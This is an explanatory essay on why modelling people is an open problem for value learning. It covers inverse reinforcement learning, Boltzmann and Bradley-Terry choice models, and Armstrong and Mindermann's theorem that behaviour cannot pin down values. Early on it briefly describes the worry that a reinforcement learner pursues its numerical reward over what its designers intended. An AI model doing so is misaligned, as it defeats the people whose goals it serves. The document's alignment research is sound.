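# Training AI models of human beings: why modelling people accurately is an open problem for value learning

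## What a model of a person contains and why value learning needs one

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, words or ratings, so that no programmer has to write the goals down. Suppose such a system has a record of a man who buys a lottery ticket most Fridays and drives to work without a seatbelt. To help him, perhaps by managing his budget or planning his journeys, the system needs some account of what he wants. He may enjoy the draw, or he may badly overestimate his chance of winning. He may find the belt so uncomfortable that he would rather accept a small risk of death than wear it, or he may never have thought about the risk. All of these explanations fit his behaviour, but they call for very different help.

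A human model connects the ticket to a want. It is a formal or trained model that links a person's values, beliefs and reasoning to their actions, which are all an observer sees.

*Value Learning*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey argued against plain reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. He feared that such a system would pursue its specific reward even where that reward differed from what its designers cared about. He proposed instead giving the system a pool of possible utility functions (numerical statements of how good each outcome is), each with a probability. The system updates the probabilities as it interacts with the world and picks actions that do well on average across the pool. Seeing someone buy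 a lottery ticket should then make some utility functions more probable and others less so, by amounts that depend entirely on the system's model of the person.

### The parts of the model

Formal work usually describes the person's surroundings first. A state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, an action is something the person can do in it, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. Steinhardt and Evans's post *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car, where the states are its possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function is the physics of the vehicle.

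A person's reward function assigns a number to each state or action for how much they value it. Their policy specifies what they would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner represents all of the person's rationality, biases and limits. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π.

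The example of the driver shows why a model of a person needs to represent the planner separately from the reward function. Suppose his reward function assigns a huge penalty to injury and a tiny one to the discomfort of a seat belt. With this reward function, a planner that ignores any risk below one in a thousand produces a policy of driving without a belt. A flawless planner can produce the same policy, but only from a different reward function, in which the discomfort outweighs the risk.

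It is harder to decide where beliefs belong in the model. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts from the everyday view that beliefs and desires together cause actions, and that people tend to choose whatever achieves their desires most efficiently given what they believe. A model can represent beliefs as a separate variable or include them in the planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann do when they list false beliefs among the effects of limited cognitive capacity. Either way, beliefs, like rewards, are latent variables, meaning quantities in the model that nobody observes.

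The word "model" can mislead readers from neighbouring fields. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, economists use it to mean a specification of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept, while reinforcement learning researchers use it to mean a transition function and a reward function. A human model is closer to the economist's kind. It also raises the problem of identification, which Rawat describes as the defining challenge of that tradition. The problem is whether the data can distinguish the true model from other models that match the observations equally well.

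A system could avoid much of this trouble by copying the policy, as imitation learning does, and for narrow tasks that can be enough. But a faithful copy of the man in the example buys lottery tickets and leaves the belt off. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers prefer a reward function to a copy when the system has to outperform people, work in new environments, or be open to inspection. Steinhardt and Evans add that people and software face different tasks and have different actions available. Even when the task is the same, an old policy can transfer poorly, as a 1930s driver's would to a self-driving car in 2016. A reward function can in principle exclude the person's mistakes, but only if it is paired with a planner that accounts for them correctly.

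### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The Bayesian form of IRL is the easiest to follow and has five steps.

1. Describe the surroundings: the states, the actions and the transition function.
2. Record what the person does, as a string of pairs of states and actions: (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), and so on.
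3. Assume a planner, and for each candidate reward function work out the policy that this planner would produce.
4. Multiply together the probabilities which that policy gives to the recorded actions. The product is the likelihood of the record under that candidate.
5. Multiply each likelihood by the candidate's prior probability, the one it had before any behaviour came in, and rescale the results so that they sum to one.

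In symbols, the last two steps are Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The procedure outputs a probability for each candidate reward function. Step 3 takes the most computation, because finding the best policy for a given reward function is hard in all but simple settings, and most practical methods approximate it. Step 3 also introduces the human model as an assumption, which no later step checks.

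The most common assumptions are that people act perfectly, or that they act perfectly apart from noise. Boltzmann rationality is the usual version of the second. It says that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the formula as

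P(π(s) = a) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on, with later rewards counting for less. β sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1.

On a single Friday, a ticket costs two dollars and pays back one dollar on average, so to someone who cares only about money, keeping the cash is worth 2 and buying the ticket is worth 1. With β = 1, the exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72. The probability of keeping the cash is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, and the probability of buying the ticket is about 27%. With β = 3 and the same values, the probability of buying the ticket falls to about 5%.

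We can use the same model to infer the man's reward function from his choices, here with two candidates, "money" and "play". Under "money", the values are as above. Under "play", the draw also gives him fun worth two dollars, so the ticket is worth 3 against 2 for the cash, and he buys it with probability 73%. He buys a ticket in four weeks out of five. With β = 1, that record has a likelihood of about 0.077 under "play" and 0.0038 under "money", a ratio of 20 to 1. If the two candidates were equally probable beforehand, "play" now has a probability of 95%. If the prior favoured "money" nine to one, "play" still has a probability of 69%. The arithmetic is correct, but neither candidate allows for a man who wants money and is wrong about the odds.

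There is some evidence that people read one another in roughly this way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze on a 17-by-9 grid, with three goals marked by letters. They told the participants that each dot was an alien heading for one of the letters, and asked at various points how likely each letter was. A model that treated the dot as a Boltzmann planner whose goal could occasionally change matched the ratings closely. It also reproduced some fairly subtle judgements. When a dot walked around a wall that had a gap in it, participants rated the goal that the gap led to as less likely, because a dot heading there would have gone straight through. The ratings are evidence of how people assign goals, but not of whether they assign them correctly. The model also didn't have to infer the dot's beliefs, because it assumed that the dot knew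 the whole maze.

Boltzmann rationality also has a theoretical defence. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites earlier work in which the rule is the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent between the options and has limited energy, measured by β, for finding out which is better. On this reading, people's choices are noisy because thinking takes energy and they sensibly stop early.

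The parameter β has to account for too many kinds of behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or posted a letter and hurried off to her next errand. A model that gives her one fixed goal can't represent either explanation and can only lower β, which amounts to treating her as erratic. β describes random slips well, but Armstrong and Mindermann stress that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that an inference that assumes noise goes wrong when someone keeps making the same mistake. Four tickets in five weeks look nothing like random slips, so the arithmetic above produced a taste for lotteries instead.

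### Ratings and comparisons

It may look as if the makers of language models have escaped all this, because they ask people directly. Typically a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such picks. The fitting needs a rule for how a pick depends on quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry rule, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. If the two responses have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

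P(rater picks A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. If a rater picks A 73% of the time, the formula gives a reward gap of 1, as in the example of the ticket and the cash. Interpreting numerical ratings also requires a human model. A common one is that a score equals the response's true quality plus random error.

The Bradley-Terry rule assumes that the rater also has a planner, and a simple one, which errs at random and errs less as the gap in reward between two answers widens. Suppose a rater short of time picks the more confident of two otherwise equal answers nine times in ten, whether or not it is correct. Under the rule, confidence is then worth about 2.2 units of reward (the natural logarithm of 9). The comparisons contain no sign that the rater was taking a shortcut. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell,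 2019) argues on similar grounds that training AI to do what people want depends on open questions about human rationality, emotion and bias, and that only experiments on people can settle them.

### Clear values or realistic people

Designers want a human model to resemble real people and to contain a definite set of values that a system can read off and act on, but each goal makes the other harder to meet.

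If a model assumes that people are perfectly rational, their behaviour pins down their values about as tightly as possible, because whatever they do must be the best way to get what they want. But the model leaves no room for mistakes. It implies that people who buy lottery tickets or drive without a seat belt value these things for their own sake, and a system that acted on this would go on providing both far into the future. It also implies that if people do little to prevent a catastrophe, the catastrophe must not matter much to them.

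Adding Boltzmann noise helps only to a limited extent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that any policy which gives every action some probability fits the Boltzmann model exactly under some reward function. Inference under this model therefore mistakes a settled bad habit for a value, and no failure of fit reveals the error. The Boltzmann model is still better than assuming perfect behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that it tolerates many kinds of error in the human model, while the assumption of perfect behaviour tolerates none. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

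*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a small example of how this happens. A simulated person in a grid world looks at most four steps ahead. There is one reward at the top of the grid and another at the bottom, and the person goes to the bottom one because only that one is close enough to see. An algorithm that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, since a Boltzmann-rational person would not otherwise go there. But the top reward could be far larger. Across the study's simulated environments, algorithms inferred rewards much less accurately when they wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when they modelled the person's irrationality correctly.

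A more realistic model would allow for false beliefs. In the lottery example, this adds a third candidate, a man who wants only money but believes that a ticket pays back three dollars on average. He has the same 73% chance of buying a ticket as the man who enjoys the draw. If the three candidates start out equally probable, the same five weeks of choices put "play" and "wrong about the odds" at 49% each and "money with correct beliefs" at 2%. More weeks of data would push the 2% towards zero, but the other two would stay tied because they predict the same choices.

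The designers therefore can't guarantee that enough data would lead to the right values, even if people worked as the model describes. Here, even if the third candidate describes the man exactly, its probability will never pass one half. Adding one bias was enough to cause this, and psychologists have documented many.

Asking him what he thinks the odds are would break this tie, but his answer is also behaviour, and using it requires another assumption about how what he says relates to what he believes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that behaviour alone puts no restriction on the reward function when the planner is unknown. Other proposals for choosing among tied models are to add a penalty during training, as engineers do to stop a network memorising its data, or to favour models that explain people as people explain one another. The essay *Goodhart* goes further and recommends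 learning values without assuming that there is one true set to find.

Discussions of value learning often confuse four difficulties that need separate treatment. The first is unidentifiability, which means that different values fit all possible data of a given kind equally well, as with the two explanations of the lottery tickets. The second is that beliefs are unobserved, so a person who acts on a false belief can look like a person with unusual desires. The third is misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters matches the real person, however much data there is. The fourth is overfitting, which means that the model fits accidental features of the training data, so its predictions about new behaviour get worse.

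## Why complete knowledge of behaviour does not reveal what a person wants

Observing the man on more Fridays would not show whether he buys lottery tickets because he enjoys the draw or because he misjudges the odds, but also observing him at work, at home and at the bank might. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered the extreme case in a thought experiment he called the easy goal inference problem. He gives a system unlimited computation and the person's complete policy, a lookup table that lists what the person would do after any series of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants.

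Such a table holds more than anyone could learn by watching the man for a lifetime. It lists what he would do if tickets cost ten dollars, if he lost his job, or if a friend had just explained the odds to him. It also lists how he would answer any question, however it was worded. Overfitting can't arise, because the table leaves no new behaviour to predict. Even with this table, Christiano considers the problem wide open, and he thinks it stays very hard even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy universe. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictors of human behaviour, and wanted to know what designers would still lack once they had them.

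His argument rests on three premises:

1. A system that predicts a person perfectly, and acts on its predictions, imitates the person and does no better.
2. To do better, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes, because that model determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to drop.
3. Predictive accuracy does not show which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

If all three hold, making a model's predictions more accurate, which is how machine learning normally improves a model, will never be enough to help people better than they help themselves.

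### Imitation and its limits

The first premise can be proved for exact copying. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a model trained on the answers of several experts, each of whom is equally likely to answer any given question. A model that fits these data perfectly gives each answer as often as the experts do on average. Its score is therefore the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

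The same paper shows that a small change is enough to get past this limit. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or move, and a setting called the temperature controls how it picks among them. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose a chess player knows the best of ten available moves but half the time picks one of the ten at random. He plays the best move 55% of the time (50% on purpose and 5% by luck) and each of the other moves 5% of the time. A model that copies him exactly gives the moves these same probabilities, so near temperature 0 it almost always plays the best move.

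Zhang and colleagues tested this on human chess games from Lichess. They trained each model only on the moves and results of games between players rated up to a certain level. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in the data.

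The first premise therefore fails for a system that copies people with their random errors removed. But picking the most common move already relies on a model of mistakes, in which the player meant the common move and the rare one is a slip. Boltzmann rationality rests on the same idea, and lowering the temperature has the same effect as raising β. This model works in chess because weak players blunder in different ways. The man in the lottery example, however, buys a ticket on four Fridays out of five, so a copy of him at a temperature near 0 would buy one every Friday.

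A predictor can also surpass the people it learned from in ways other than removing noise. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists selecting skills and generalising them to new cases. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a predictor can estimate what someone who has never existed would do, although it can't go beyond what some conceivable human could do. A designer might ask for the choices of a much better-informed version of the lottery player. That could improve his decisions considerably, but the designer has to specify which of his traits the better version keeps. Asking for "this man without his mistakes" assumes that the designer can already tell his mistakes from what he wants.

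### Settling for imitation or for narrow tasks

The second premise matters only if a system has to do better than the people it learns from, and some researchers see merit in systems that only imitate people. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each is mistaken. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that can ask its human demonstrator for help. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting instead has an upper limit. The imitator also asks for help less and less often.

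These results concern safety and are compatible with Christiano's premise, since even a safe imitator of the lottery player still buys tickets. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues more modestly that imitators could serve as research assistants on other approaches to alignment.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that start from a purely predictive model and incur a penalty for straying from it. The reward moves them away from pure imitation. When that reward comes from people's ratings, it depends on a model of how raters make mistakes.

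Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains. People driving from one place to another behave more or less rationally, and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that the same approach could design a city, run a company or set good policies, because those decisions have consequences far beyond any simple domain. Some tasks also have a goal that is known independently of behaviour. The rules of chess define winning, so nobody has to infer it from weak players' blunders. The second premise applies where behaviour is the main evidence about the goal and the system is meant to improve on that behaviour.

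A reader of Christiano's post suggested a fallback: when a person's preference is unclear, the system could protect their ability to choose, even if the outcome is predictably worse for them. This would prevent some harm, but the system would still have to recognise which preferences are unclear. A designer who considers only one explanation of the lottery tickets will not notice that the preference is unclear.

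### Equal accuracy and opposite advice

The third premise has a short proof in a simple setting. Suppose two worlds produce the same records of a person's behaviour, but the best action for the person differs between them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that any method which uses only those records, however many there are, has an error rate of at least one half in one of the two worlds. Because the records are the same, the method recommends the first action with the same probability, q, in both worlds, and the second with a probability of at most 1 − q. At least one of these probabilities is no greater than a half, so the method is wrong at least half the time in the world where that action is best.

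The paper adds that direct and reliable statements of preference, or experiments on the person, could distinguish the worlds. But the complete policy already includes the person's response to every question and experiment, and treating any response as reliable requires an assumption about the planner, as it did with the lottery player's answer about the odds.

A choice of dessert is enough to show what is at stake. Someone always picks cake over salad, and the salad is worth 0 to them. Three explanations fit:

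| Type of person | Value of the cake | How they choose | Choice | Best help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | Take the better option | Cake | Serve cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | Take the worse option | Cake | Serve salad, whatever they pick |
| Present-biased | 3 now and −4 later, so −1 in full | Count the later part at half: 3 − 2 = +1 | Cake | Let them order in advance |

All three explanations predict the choice perfectly. A system that adopted the first would keep providing cake, and each serving would leave the person worse off if either of the other two were true.

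More observations seem to help at first. Suppose the person has to order on Monday for Saturday. The pleasure and the harm are now both in the future, so someone with a present bias counts both at half and values the cake at 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. They order salad on Monday but would still take cake if offered it on Saturday. If the cake has one fixed value for the rational person, they choose cake on both days, so the two explanations predict different orders on Monday.

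But a rational person's reward function doesn't have to give the cake one fixed value. They may value a treat taken on impulse at +1 and a treat planned in advance at −0.5, in which case they would also order salad on Monday and take cake on Saturday. The anti-rational explanation also fits if both signs are reversed. The reward function can assign a separate value to every other situation in the lookup table, so even the complete table doesn't rule these explanations out.

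The same freedom can lead an AI system to interpret a sensible choice as a mistake. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two examples of inferences that can fit a person's behaviour exactly. An AI system might infer that someone drinks coffee only because they can't wake up without it, and help them to drink less. It might also infer that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, since after trying it they would behave as though they wanted it.

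Christiano thinks the human brain most likely evolved to do something like maximise reproductive success. An objective standard of error based on that function would not capture what people mean when they ask what a person wants.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result behind the cake example. They give the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy π and of the surroundings, so that watching any longer would teach the observer nothing. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Their first theorem has two parts:

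- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p is able to produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first part holds because we can define a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given, even one that values only stubbing one's toe. The second part only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call both parts trivial, but the theorem is important because it implies that behaviour rules out no reward functions and only those planners that could never have produced it.

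In the Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, the difficulty appears in the likelihood. To find out how probable the behaviour is under a reward function, one has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The last term is the prior probability of each planner, which someone must supply before the formula can be evaluated. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no set of facts implies what ought to be the case.

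Other kinds of unidentifiability were already familiar. Behaviour can't reveal the scale of a person's rewards, because doubling every reward changes no decision, but this is harmless. Some reward functions look alike only because the observer has seen too few environments, and observing more can distinguish them if the person acts perfectly. Even for a rational agent with fixed beliefs, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of reward functions that lead to the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add a kind of unidentifiability that comes from not knowing how the person makes mistakes, and observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily remove it.

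How much an observer can infer therefore depends on how much they assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a person is still learning to act well and their average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. Their behaviour reveals the preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how they value the alternatives. An observer could learn that the person prefers cake to salad, but not by how much. Assuming Boltzmann rationality lets the observer infer more, because how often the person picks a worse option then indicates how much worse they consider it. But the paper notes that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need perfect estimates of each action's value, which people, with their limited minds, don't have.

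### The cost of not knowing

A system that doesn't know the reward function might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Regret measures how far a policy falls short. For a policy π and a reward function R, starting in state s, it is

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s)

Here V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy for R would collect, and V^π(s) is what π collects. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on such caution for systems whose reward signal may be false. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to human behaviour by treating the person's policy as a corrupted signal of what the person wants. If every reward function remains possible, then for any policy π,

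max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In other words, the worst case for the most cautious policy is at least half as bad as the worst case for any policy.

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose a system plans ten dinners. Under one reward function cake is worth 1 and salad 0, and under the mirror image cake is worth 0 and salad 1. If the system serves cake k times, its regret is 10 − k under the first and k under the second. These add up to 10, so the larger is always at least 5, and the system can keep it to 5 only by serving each dish five times. The greatest possible regret is 10, when the person gets the wrong dish every night. In general, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's totals under a reward function R and its mirror image 1 − R add up to the number of steps, so any gain under one is an equal loss under the other.

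Alex Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), derives a similar bound. In its simplest example, the true reward function values only one of two states, so no policy can do better in the worst case than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

This worst-case result gives full weight to reward functions that nobody believes in. If a system had good reason to be 99% sure that its user likes cake, the expected loss from serving cake every night would be only 0.1 dinners in every ten. The bound matters because behaviour alone provides no such reason. Assuming that the reward signal is mostly correct isn't always enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of environments in which at most two states have a false reward. A system that knows this and tries to maximise the true reward can still settle permanently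 on a nearly worthless state, because it can't tell whether the state that looks best is one of the two. With ten suspect states, its average loss per step approaches 0.9, where 1 would be the worst possible.

### Simplicity does not break the tie

Scientists face a similar difficulty whenever infinitely many curves pass through the same data points, and they usually prefer the simplest. The planner in the proof of the first theorem looks like a cheat, so one would expect a preference for simplicity to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, and find three degenerate pairs that fit any policy and are nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be:

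- The indifferent planner, which always returns π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account the cake eater wants nothing and eats cake anyway.
- The greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. The cake eater wants exactly what they do, at every moment.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function. The cake eater hates everything they do and always does it.

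The three degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, because each can be built from the policy π. Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces π, so a few extra instructions turn a program for the simplest compatible pair into a program for π. A few more turn that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits, running the planner takes 50 more, and converting π into the indifferent pair takes another 50. The indifferent pair then takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

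A second result concerns the correct pair itself. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then does what p would do. The two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If a planner and a reward function correctly describe a person, negating both gives a pair that predicts the same behaviour and has a program of about the same length. Favouring the simpler program therefore doesn't help distinguish what the person wants from the opposite.

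Armstrong, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, explains why physicists can ignore the choice between theories that make identical predictions. No observation could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, and engineers could use either one to build the same satellites. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI system that maximised one would do very different things from a system that maximised the other.

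Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time, and sketch a proof that the indifferent pair is still near the minimum. The greedy pairs are too, provided the planner can read the program that computes the reward function. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair keeps one of the two trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest can get around this rule. Rohin Shah, who edited the sequence of posts that includes Armstrong's short version of the argument, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He regards it as suggestive but not conclusive about the penalties engineers use in machine learning.

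### What remains a conjecture

The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the reasonable pair, the one that matches people's own judgements of what is a want and what is a mistake, is more complex. It might even be the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex, but they label this claim a conjecture.

Their best argument is that a reasonable pair contains more information than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair implies how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. For instance, it has to explain why the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods in experiments, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Under the indifferent pair, the person never falls short of anything. If no short program can compute these shortfalls from the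 policy, the reasonable pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. The argument is weakest in assuming that no such program exists, because a long list of shortfalls might still follow from the policy by some short rule that nobody has found.

The other arguments are more indirect. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In one experiment, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Which pair is reasonable therefore seems to depend on who is judging and when, and the policy would lack that information. Philosophers and economists have also long searched for a general rule without success. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this failure indicates that the task is difficult but proves nothing.

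The result about the negated pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, the negated pair would be only slightly more complex.

How close the pairs are in length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is written "0" and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, have short programs. They admit that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. The exact lengths matter because a typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit. A gap of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times more probable than another, so two pairs whose lengths differ by "a small constant" may have very different probabilities. This problem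 affects the negated pair less, because "take the largest" and "take the smallest" are equally long in any ordinary language.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper also complained that if the constant is large, an enormous number of pairs count as being among the simplest, so being one of them means little. The reviewer found the claim about the reasonable pair unjustified in the draft, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. They thought that the regret bound added little to the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, and that the result on simplicity was the real contribution. Another reviewer objected that the paper contained no human data, and that the usual methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward function. The theorems hold for any behaviour, so the lack of data doesn't weaken them. The objection about performance is fair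 for tasks where a system only has to match an expert, as Christiano had conceded.

### How people read one another

People usually judge one another's wishes well enough for everyday life, even though behaviour fits every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too. When people agree about what someone wants, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not get from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions. Armstrong's later post *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, and that we could predict behaviour without attributing any.

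This reply explains how agreement is possible, but people can agree and still be wrong. One reader of Armstrong's short version said that scams and quarrels happen when people misjudge each other's intentions. Another answered that people read each other well only because they mostly deal with others like themselves.

Designers could try writing down some of the assumptions that people share. One reader thought that a single example would help a lot. That morning he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, so he thought designers could reject any reward function that preferred the stabbing. Armstrong agreed that it is easy to reject a particular reward function, but replied that a vast number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He argued that excluding them all would take so much added information that designers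 would in effect be writing the right reward function by hand. The example also assumes that the man wanted the sandwich, which is the kind of fact the system was supposed to infer. Another reader proposed keeping only planners that run quickly and serve their reward functions well, then observed that this tends to pick out things that people pursue as a means to something else.

Knowing how a mind works might help where behaviour does not, but even a complete description can leave open what it wants. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses a second button instead. Its entire program is known, yet the program is consistent with three interpretations: the switch forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it to act on them, or changed what it enjoys.

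In another example, from the paper's appendix, a person's inner workings are more informative. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and neither explanation makes her irrational. If her thinking were a program, one could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when her chance of winning is above one half or below it. That works only if the part labelled as an estimate of the cards really is one, and the parts of a human brain are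 not labelled.

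## Beliefs and other mental states that cannot be observed

Alice's decision to call Bob's bet was ambiguous even though she played rationally under both explanations. A rational choice depends on both what a person wants and what they expect to happen, but an observer sees only the choice. So even an observer who knows exactly how a person makes decisions may be unable to infer their values from their behaviour.

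Suppose that A and B each decide every morning whether to carry an umbrella. A thinks the probability of rain is 0.1 and minds getting wet at 30. B thinks it is 0.6 and minds at 5. The umbrella keeps its owner completely dry, so its expected benefit is

A: 0.1 × 30 = 3

B: 0.6 × 5 = 3

Both will carry an umbrella if the inconvenience is no more than 3. An observer could offer them umbrellas of every weight and would see the same choices from both, because each choice depends only on the probability they assign to rain multiplied by how much they mind it. Someone who is certain of rain and minds it at 3 would also make the same choices. Randomness in their choices doesn't distinguish them either. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each has a 73% chance of carrying an umbrella whose inconvenience is 2. Watching more mornings improves the estimate of the product but can't reveal the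 two factors.

Then it starts to pour as they reach the door. A will now accept up to 30 units of inconvenience to stay dry, and B only up to 5. If fetching an umbrella from upstairs is 10 units of inconvenience, A should go back for it and B should leave without one. A system that had predicted both perfectly on ordinary mornings would have no basis for giving them different advice.

An AI system could change what people believe by giving them an accurate forecast. People want help from AI systems partly because the systems may know things they don't, so a useful system will often change its users' beliefs. The system's record of their behaviour comes from before that change.

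### What choices reveal about a rational person

Pranjal Rawat and John Rust, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the general version of this problem, which econometricians have studied since the 1990s. Their standard model of a person has three hidden parts:

- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the person gives to each possible next state s′.
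- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next period counts compared with this one.

Together they determine the total value that the person sees in an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value the person expects from s′ onwards. Suppose the observer knows how often the person takes each action in each state. With the scale of the noise set to 1, those frequencies satisfy

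log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing a over a′. Someone who carries the umbrella 73% of the time has log-odds of about 1, so carrying it is worth 1 more to them than leaving it. Choices reveal only these differences between action values, not the level of Q or how much of a difference comes from rewards, beliefs or discounting.

With ten states and three actions, a complete policy consists of only 20 independent numbers, two for each state. But the person has 301 unknowns: 30 rewards, 270 independent probabilities and a discount factor.

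A person might skip a gym session because its expected benefit (1.8) is smaller than the burden of the effort (2). The benefit is the product of how much they value better health, how likely they think exercise is to improve it, and how much weight they give the future. Someone who doesn't care much about health could arrive at 1.8 through 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.9. Someone who cares a great deal but doubts that exercise works could arrive at it through 20 × 0.1 × 0.9, and someone who gives the future little weight through 20 × 0.9 × 0.1. Evidence that exercise works would change the doubter's mind, while an immediate reward for going would do more to persuade the person who gives the future little weight.

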